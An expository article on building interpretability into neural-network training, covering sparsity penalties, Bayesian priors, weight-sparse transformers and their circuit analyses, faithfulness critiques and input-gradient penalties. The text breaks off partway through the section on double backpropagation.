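# Training neural networks to be interpretable: sparsity penalties, Bayesian rule models and human feedback in the objective

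## How interpretability enters a training objective

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is a function that takes inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of a stroke. Neural networks compute the prediction in layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, and even a network with a few dozen units has too many weights for a person to follow the calculation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers use the word "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, often without defining it.

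Most work on interpretability starts from a finished model. A researcher may map the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output, or fit a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) that imitates a network's predictions. Lipton classes such methods as post-hoc interpretability, since they give people information about the model without changing it. But the explanation may not match the model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They say that the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was important, and wrongly inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself. They add that the real score's dependence on race remains unclear, because nobody outside the company can inspect the formula.

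The alternative is to change the training so that it favours models that are accurate and that people can follow. This can plausibly work because, as Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Beyond Sparsity*, deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy, and some may be easier to understand.

### The penalised objective

Before training, the designer fixes the form of the model but not its weights. The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the weights, and loss(θ) measures how badly the model with those weights predicts the training examples. A common loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The loss on one example is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. Training searches for the θ with the lowest loss. For a neural network, the usual method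 is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Nothing in the loss depends on whether a person can follow the model. The simplest remedy is to add a term that does:

minimise loss(θ) + λ · Ω(θ)

Here Ω(θ) (omega) is the interpretability penalty, a number that grows as the model becomes harder to understand by some computable measure. The penalty strength λ (lambda), which is zero or positive, sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error. When λ is zero, the objective is ordinary training. This form of objective is older than its use for interpretability. Polson and Sokolov (2019), in *Bayesian Regularization*, trace it to the Soviet mathematician Tikhonov, who used such penalties to stabilise problems in which a slight change in the data greatly alters the solution.

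Suppose training must choose between two models. Model A has a loss of 0.30 and a complexity of 10, and model B has a loss of 0.33 and a complexity of 4. B's loss is 0.03 higher and its complexity is 6 units lower, so the objective, loss plus λ times complexity, is equal for the two models when 6λ = 0.03, or λ = 0.005. Above that value, B has the lower objective. The penalty strength λ therefore sets how much extra loss the designer will accept for each unit of complexity removed.

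A third candidate, C, with a loss of 0.32 and a complexity of 8, shows a limit of the method.

| Model | Loss | Complexity | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.002 | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 10 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.32 | 8 | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.33 | 4 | 0.330 | 0.338 | 0.350 | 0.370 |

None of the three models is worse than another on both accuracy and complexity. Together they form the accuracy-complexity frontier, or Pareto front, which is the set of models for which no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A model with a loss of 0.34 and a complexity of 6 would lie off the frontier, since B is both more accurate and simpler. Raising λ step by step moves the solution along the frontier from A to B. C is never the solution, because it beats A only when λ is above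 0.01 and beats B only when λ is below 0.0025.

Researchers usually report their results as a curve showing how accuracy and interpretability change with the penalty strength λ. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) traces this curve for a toy regression problem and calls the loss of accuracy the "price of interpretability". Wu and colleagues train networks at many penalty strengths and plot each network's complexity against its predictive quality. A single trained model is little evidence of how good a penalty is, since a different λ might have given a better tradeoff. Researchers disagree about whether real problems require any such tradeoff, and Rudin and colleagues deny that there is evidence for a general one.

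Rudin and colleagues mention two ways to choose λ. The user can state the trade-off they want, or the designer can use cross-validation, which holds back parts of the training data in turn and measures the error on them. Cross-validation usually measures only prediction error, so it selects the λ that gives the best predictions, and the resulting model may still be too large for its readers to understand.

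### Constraints

The same wish can take the form of a limit:

minimise loss(θ) subject to Ω(θ) ≤ t

where t is the largest complexity that the designer will allow. With t = 8 in the example above, A is out of bounds and the solution is C, the model that no value of λ could reach. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the search for the best-performing model at a given level of interpretability as a fundamental problem of the field. Finding the most accurate classification tree of a given size is one instance of it.

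The best-known constraint of this kind comes from statistics. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) fitted such models under a cap on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In one example he predicted the level of a prostate cancer marker from eight clinical measures. He set the cap at 44% of the sum from an unconstrained fit, chosen by a form of cross-validation. Five of the eight coefficients became exactly zero, so the model used only the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles.

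Tibshirani notes that his cap is equivalent to a penalty with a λ that depends on t. This holds because the squared error of a linear model and the sum of absolute values are both convex, meaning roughly that their graphs have no separate valleys. A neural network's loss is not convex, and neither is a complexity measure that changes in whole steps, such as the number of rules. In those cases a cap and a penalty can give different models, as they did for C.

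Penalties and constraints also serve different purposes. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) uses both in one objective. It puts qualities that are desirable but can be traded for accuracy in the penalty, and qualities that are required in the constraint. For instance, a scoring system for doctors may need whole-number coefficients so that a doctor can add up the points by hand, while a short list of inputs may be only a preference.

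The most reliable constraint on a neural network is often built into its structure. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) derive penalties and structures from the same set of conditions and compare their guarantees. A penalty can apply to any network but only encourages the desired property locally, while a suitable structure guarantees it for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For example, if the last stage of a fruit classifier receives only scores for roundness and size, changing the photograph's background cannot change the answer unless it changes one of those scores.

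An interpretability constraint can make it harder to find a model that fits the data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint on learning without specifying the constraint, and points to cases where finding a simple logical formula that fits the data is computationally intractable but finding a larger one is feasible.

### Penalties as priors

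The third form is a probability distribution over models. Before seeing any data, the designer gives each θ a prior probability p(θ), which is higher for the models that the designer would rather have. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of θ after seeing the data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

The factor p(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if θ were the right model, and ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on θ". The MAP model (from "maximum a posteriori") is the one with the highest posterior probability. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

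−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + constant

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the θ that maximises the posterior minimises the left-hand side. On the right, −log p(D | θ) is a loss. For a classifier, it is the logarithmic loss described above, summed over the examples instead of averaged. For a model of a continuous quantity with normally distributed errors, it is proportional to the squared error, apart from a constant. The term −log p(θ) depends only on the model and is the penalty. Maximising likelihood times prior is therefore the same as minimising loss plus penalty. *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* (Williams, 1994) sets out this correspondence for neural networks.

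The Laplace prior of his title gives each weight θⱼ the density

p(θⱼ) = (λ/2) · exp(−λ|θⱼ|)

which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The negative logarithm of this density is λ|θⱼ| plus a constant. If the weights are independent under the prior, the terms add up:

−log p(θ) = λ · Σ|θⱼ| + constant

The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty, which Tibshirani capped. The average absolute size of a weight under the prior is 1/λ, so a larger λ concentrates the prior closer to zero. If the loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, the matching penalty strength is λ/n, so the same prior has less influence as n grows.

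Williams also shows why this prior sets some weights to exactly zero. The slope of λ|θⱼ| is λ however small the weight becomes. A weight at zero therefore stays there unless moving it lowers the loss at a rate greater than λ, and the designer can delete the connections whose weights stay at zero. A Gaussian prior penalizes the squared weights instead. The slope of that penalty approaches zero as the weight does, so weights become small without reaching zero.

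Interpreting the L1 penalty as a prior has limits. Under a Laplace prior, only the peak of the posterior is sparse. A random draw from that posterior has no zero coefficients, with probability one, according to *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014). *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) argues against treating the L1 penalty as a belief about the weights, since MAP solutions can deviate substantially from the prior that produced them. These limits matter less for interpretability, because a designer can use the prior to express a preference for short models without believing that the world is simple.

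Expressing interpretability as a prior is useful in practice because a prior can apply to things other than weights. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) puts the prior on whole models and estimates it from people's responses. Bayesian rule lists put it on ordered lists of if-then rules.

### What the penalty measures

All three forms need a number for Ω, so researchers replace human understanding with a proxy, a quantity that can be computed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider tests that rely only on proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, and they list the question of which proxies suit which applications as an open problem. Much of the work on training objectives uses proxies without that validation, and training can lower a proxy without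 making the model easier to follow.

In this work, "interpretable" usually has one of three meanings. One is sparsity, which means that the model uses few inputs or few weights. Sparsity can be measured by counting the nonzero weights, a count known as the L0 norm. But the count changes in whole-number jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Polson and Sokolov note that minimising an objective that includes the L0 norm is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large models. The L1 penalty is a smoother substitute for the count, which is itself a proxy for interpretability. Rudin and colleagues consider sparsity part of interpretability for most tables of meaningful features, but ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

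Another meaning is simulatability, which Lipton defines as a person's ability to work through every step from the input and the model's parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The direct test is to give people the model and an input and ask them for the output. Training a network takes thousands of steps, and nobody can run a user study at each one, so Wu and colleagues instead train a decision tree to imitate the network and count the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach a prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for the same reason. The choice of count matters because a full tree with 511 questions uses only nine of them for any one case, which makes it quick to use but still very hard to take in as a whole. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a deep tree can be less transparent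 than a compact neural network.

The remaining meaning of interpretability is agreement with expert knowledge. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A doctor would spot the error at once, but training can use the doctor's knowledge only after someone has turned it into a formula, such as a rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk, or a penalty on the model's sensitivity to inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant.

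Researchers often judge the resulting models by AUC and fidelity. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC depends on the mix of cases, and Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility-treatment model whose reported AUC was inflated because the sample included many obvious cases. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simple stand-in model gives the same prediction as the network it imitates. If a tree and a network agree on 95 patients out of 100, the fidelity is 95%, whether or not those predictions are correct.

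## Setting most weights to zero

The L1 penalty can make zero the best value for a weight, but plain gradient descent rarely lands exactly on it. Only a weight of exactly zero removes a connection from the network, so a reader still has to check whether a weight of 0.001 matters.

The penalty's slope has the same size λ everywhere except at zero, so gradient descent with step size η moves a weight by ηλ towards zero at every step, in addition to any move that lowers the prediction loss. Suppose ηλ is 0.05 and the prediction loss does not depend on the weight. A weight of 0.03 then moves to −0.02, back to 0.03, and so on without settling. A smaller step size makes these swings smaller, but the weight still steps over zero instead of landing on it.

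The standard remedy is soft-thresholding, which handles the loss and the penalty separately. The algorithm first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which brings the weight to some value u. It then sets

w = sign(u) · max(|u| − ηλ, 0)

With ηλ = 0.05, a value of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and a value of 0.03 becomes 0. The formula gives the exact w that minimizes (w − u)²/2 + ηλ|w|, which balances closeness to u against the penalty. For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − u + ηλ, which is zero at w = u − ηλ. If u is positive but smaller than ηλ, that point is below zero, where the penalty slopes the other way and this slope formula doesn't apply. The minimum is then at w = 0.

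Soft-thresholding also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero, because the L1 penalty grows with the size of a weight. The L0 norm counts nonzero weights regardless of size, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) instead multiply each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1, which has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0. Training adjusts that probability. The expected number of nonzero gates changes smoothly with these probabilities, so gradient descent can minimise it.

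LassoNet (2021) applies the idea to whole input features. Each feature has a direct linear weight to the output as well as weights into the first hidden layer, and the absolute value of each hidden weight can be at most a fixed multiple M of the linear weight's. If M is 10 and a feature's linear weight is 0.02, its hidden weights can be at most 0.2 in absolute value. If the linear weight is zero, the feature cannot enter the hidden layer, so an L1 penalty on the linear weights selects features for the whole network. Every prediction then uses the same shorter list of inputs, whereas a penalty on input gradients can favour a different short list for each case. But the hidden layers, which are the source of most of the difficulty in interpreting a language model, may remain as dense as before.

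### Weight-sparse transformers

Language models are usually transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from the tokens before it. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Every layer reads from these channels and adds to them in two stages. The first, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons that process each token separately. In an ordinary, dense transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every channel, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a dense network fits the computation of a much larger, sparser network into too few neurons.

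Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025; presented at ICML 2026). They fix the number of nonzero weights, a constraint in the sense of the previous section, so they have no penalty strength to tune. After every step of AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent, they keep the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix with entries 0.41, −0.38, 0.22 and 0.03 could keep two, it would become 0.41, −0.38, 0 and 0. Unlike soft-thresholding, this leaves the remaining weights at full size. The optimiser still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight.

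Training starts with a dense network. The permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The constraint covers the connections between neurons, the biases and the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Gao and colleagues exempted one dense table, which adjusts the prediction according to the latest token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. The team also tried a modified version of Louizos and colleagues' random gates on a toy language task and got a slightly higher loss than with their own method at every level of sparsity.

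The activations, the values that neurons and channels take on a particular input, are also sparse, but only mildly. In most places in the network, the model keeps the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. They were trained on Python code written by two of OpenAI's larger models: 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more ordinary code. Python suits this research because it contains many small decisions with one right answer, such as which bracket must come next, but the findings therefore come from a narrow kind of text.

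### Finding a circuit and measuring it

Even with most of its weights set to zero, a model is too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that handles each task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must use an earlier line to tell whether a variable holds a string or a set.

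A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention stage), or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give each node an adjustable number and keep the node if that number is positive. They replace the activation of every other node with its average over the training data, a procedure known as mean ablation. The search then minimises

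task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

which is the penalised objective of the previous section, applied to the choice of nodes after the weights are final. Like the L0 norm, this count changes in jumps, so the algorithm substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it calculates gradients. Finally it adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss. The standard target was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

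Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of edges in these circuits across the 20 tasks. They acknowledge that this is a proxy.

At any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss (average error on ordinary text). Matching the pretraining loss rules out that the sparse model's circuits were simpler only because it was a worse model overall. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since they reached the target loss with every other node fixed at its average value. They were also necessary, since ablating them while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced task performance.

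With the total number of weights held constant, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss, moving the network along the accuracy-complexity frontier. Widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because each neuron then had fewer connections. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

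### Three circuits examined by hand

The team also spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they seemed simple. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this model's tokeniser, the opening quotation mark is joined to a round bracket, so the two possible tokens are a bracket with a double quote and one with a single quote.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to these tokens. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it roughly detects quotation marks in general. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign records the type. One attention head in layer 10 then carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the quote detector supplies the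 key and the type neuron supplies the value. The query is practically constant, so at the end of the string the head matches the opening quote and copies a positive or negative number from it. The sign of that number determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The neurons and attention channels in this description have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think this small total means a researcher might be able to trace such a circuit without starting from a task. Some, but not all, of the nodes had the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

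The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two. The model needs two if the list is inside another list. Three channels detect opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. The average measures nesting depth. A second head promotes the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor way to count, so the researchers could predict two kinds of failure. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 10 tokens, for an average of 0.2. If the list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 of a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with a single bracket. It also failed in the opposite direction when a code comment with unmatched opening brackets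 came before a flat list and raised the average. Lengthening the list to dilute the average also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size because they concern the complete model and inputs outside the original task, where a description that merely fitted the task data could easily have been wrong. But the description is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The six channels it covers have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges. They also removed some parts that they judged redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, copies the variable's name to the place where the variable is defined and later uses the name to look up the type. The team says it only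 partly understands this circuit.

### The cost of training this way

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, according to Gao and colleagues. Multiplying by zero is unnecessary work, but graphics processors reach full speed only on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Zeros scattered through a matrix leave no solid blocks, and moving a mostly empty block from memory wastes bandwidth. Training is also inefficient because the network begins dense, the optimiser keeps records for every weight, and many neurons end up never active.

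Gao and colleagues suggest several software improvements that could recover some of the lost efficiency. But they expect that networks with scattered zeros will never approach the efficiency of dense ones, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space to route each weight individually. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a new model as a drawback the team accepts in exchange for very clean circuits.

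The team also could not scale its models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of the field, still lists this limit, along with the amount of computation required. In the post that announced the work, Leo Gao (2025) wrote that frontier models are unlikely to be pretrained this way, and that the long-term aim is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which is thousands of times more, though the comparison is loose because those parameters are dense.

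The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are pairs of simple maps between the two models' activations, with one pair before each attention and MLP stage. One map translated the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other did the reverse. The training objective penalised translation errors. It also penalised differences between the dense model's predictions and those from runs that began in one model and switched to the other at some layer. This pushed the sparse model to perform computations similar to the dense model's at the same depth.

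Gao and colleagues tested whether a change in the sparse model would have the expected effect in the dense one. In a four-layer sparse model, they picked a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string with a double quote, calculated the change that would make the channel look as it does for a single quote, and passed that change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on a channel that marks lines of code which should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the right direction. The results show that the translation can work for two hand-picked channels, but they do not establish that the dense model computes its answers through the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

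### Whether the circuits describe the model

The search used to find circuits in these experiments favors those with few nodes and low task loss, but it doesn't require them to do what the full model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) investigates whether they do, using two-layer models trained on simple children's stories.

Drori mostly replicated the main result of Gao and colleagues. On two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues had counted edges. Drori also removed nodes by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in these models.

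Drori then ran the search on a task that the model had never learned. In this altered task, the correct word after a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. It is somewhat reassuring that the altered task took more nodes. But a circuit of 30 nodes is weak evidence of how the model performs a task, because the search can find one that size even for a task the model never learned.

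Other circuits reached the right answers differently from the full model. In one case, an attention head in the full model attended from the last word to the name, but after pruning it attended evenly to all the words. The pruned circuit still worked because it kept only channels that were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. In another case, a node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

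The clearest failure concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. In the data for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules. The full model was right on 81% of those, so it cannot have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many found only the rule that uses the second name.

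One cause may be normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. With most nodes gone, the activations are smaller, so normalisation amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect that many had in the full model. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Their generalisation to same-gender sentences improved in one model and got worse in another, so the change did not reliably make them more faithful. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off.

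Drori concludes that the search algorithm is flawed, and that the results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is promising. That seems right, but a flaw in the search weakens the case for the 16-fold reduction, which depends on the same kind of search. Gao and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They report that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that any value an irrelevant node takes in ordinary text can harmlessly replace its actual value. Drori's criticism applies less to the failures they predicted in bracket-counting, because those failures appeared in the unpruned model.

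### Interpreting one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single nonzero weights instead of circuits. They looked for the inputs on which each weight matters, across the whole training distribution instead of one task. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and recorded how much each prediction changed. They then gave the passages with the largest changes to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions. Each description is a short Python function that returns true or false for a given position in the text. For example, one might return true if the current word is "import" or "from".

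To score a description, the researchers switched the weight on only where the function returned true. Let E be the loss of the full model, E(off) the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and E(f) the loss with the weight active only where the function f is true. Then

recovery = (E(off) − E(f)) / (E(off) − E)

A second quantity, the inverse, uses the same formula with the weight active only where f is false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so each description's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the full model and 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight active only where f is true, recovery is 0.9. If it is 2.008 with the weight active only where f is false, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75 and was true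 at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes descriptions that score well because they are true almost everywhere.

The researchers applied this to the Python model of Gao and colleagues, to a sparse and a dense model from Drori with the same architecture and training text, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They then tested the descriptions on text they had not used to write them. The stricter version of this test required a reliably high average score across ten separate samples.

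| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which agree with the single-sample figures. The later paper's abstract gives 12–31%, which matches neither column. The ten-sample figures are safer to use because much of what looked interpretable in the dense models depended on which text the researchers sampled.

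Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. The share of weights that are reliably interpretable is about six times higher in the sparse one. The Python model's higher rate may be partly due to code having more rigid patterns than prose. Weights with a large effect on the loss were reliably interpretable most often, at roughly a quarter in the sparse models. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, several of which concerned numbers with a particular count of digits.

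Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict check. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound, because a short function over neighbouring tokens cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the single-weight rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but it never changed the order of the four models. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

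### Cheaper routes to sparsity

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests overcoming the inefficiency either by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Researchers have since tried both approaches.

The easiest option is to delete a trained network's least important weights, which has long been used to make models smaller. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer, an image classifier, then retrained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang found a circuit that reproduced the model's own decisions, limited the amplification through normalisation, and compared only circuits that matched their models equally well. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense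 model's, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and those of the main pruned models needed between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more.

This result affects how to interpret the 16-fold figure for language models. When most weights in a network are zero, any set of nodes has fewer edges between them, so counting edges favours sparse models whether or not their computation is simpler. That seems to explain the entire reduction in Zhang's models. It is unlikely to explain the entire reduction in models trained with sparse weights, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. Networks trained with sparse weights may arrange their computation differently from networks pruned after training. However, the two studies used different kinds of model, and no experiment here compares both methods on the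 same network.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of a dense model by a product of two sparse matrices instead of deleting weights. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few channels and write to a few others, and researchers can switch these units on and off to look for circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices and then fine-tuned the remaining values. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The replacement needed 20.6 million tokens of text, while training from scratch needed 2.9 billion.

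The saving is large, but both models were only about 68% sparse, while 99.9% of the weights are zero in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The comparison does not show that a dense model would still work after being rewritten to be that sparse. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly affected its performance, which suggests that the search missed the parts that mattered.

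*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another way to modify existing models, making their attention patterns sparse while preserving the original pretraining loss. It leaves open whether the same pressure toward sparsity during the original training would give simpler circuits.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) also trains a model from scratch but constrains its activations instead of its weights. Each MLP in the five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active can pass on a signal for each token. As a test of interpretability, a language model described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss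 and 50% for chance. A dense model of the same width reached 66.7%, so most of the gain comes from the sparsity rather than the extra neurons. Lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant.

That is a much smaller drawback than needing 100 to 1,000 times the computation, though the two figures measure different things and the model was trained only on short children's stories. Sparse activations also leave each neuron connected to every channel, so they make the units easier to name but don't remove connections between them. Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each explains a single prediction, and the search set all other neurons to zero, as Drori's did.

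Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. This is evidence against the belief that the neurons of ordinary models are hopelessly tangled, which is part of the case for special training. If the finding holds widely, a dense model may need less untangling than the designers of sparse ones assume, and the large amount of compute that sparse training takes becomes harder to justify.

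## Penalising input gradients to get short explanations

Sparse weights make a network's internal connections easier to trace, but someone affected by a single prediction may only want to know which inputs mattered in that case. For example, a doctor who sees a high predicted risk of death may want to know whether it comes from the patient's age or a blood test. The input gradient is one way to answer this, and penalising it can shorten the answer.

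An input gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as each input feature changes slightly. If the model f has D input features, the gradient at a particular input x is a list of D slopes, gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. For small changes δ in the features,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_Dδ_D

The right-hand side is a linear model whose coefficients are the slopes, so a reader can treat the network as linear near x. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂, the output at (3, 2) is 6 and the slopes are 2 and 3. The linear model predicts that raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 will change the output by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the actual change is −0.11. For changes of 2 instead of 0.1, the linear model predicts an output of 4, but the true output is 0.

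A feature with a slope of zero drops out of the linear model, so an explanation with few nonzero slopes is short. Other methods also explain a prediction with a small linear model, but they fit it to many altered copies of the input. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that this can be too slow to repeat for a whole dataset at every training step. Calculating the slopes is much faster, because backpropagation, which calculates gradients for the weights, can also calculate them for the inputs.

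### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun introduced a penalty on input gradients in 1992 to help networks generalise to new data. Ross restates their objective for classifiers, in which each example contributes

loss + λ · Σ_d (∂loss/∂x_d)²

The penalty is small if slight changes to the input barely affect the loss. Its name, double backpropagation, comes from the way each training step works:

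1. The algorithm runs the network forward and calculates the loss.
2. It backpropagates from the loss to the inputs, which gives one slope per feature.
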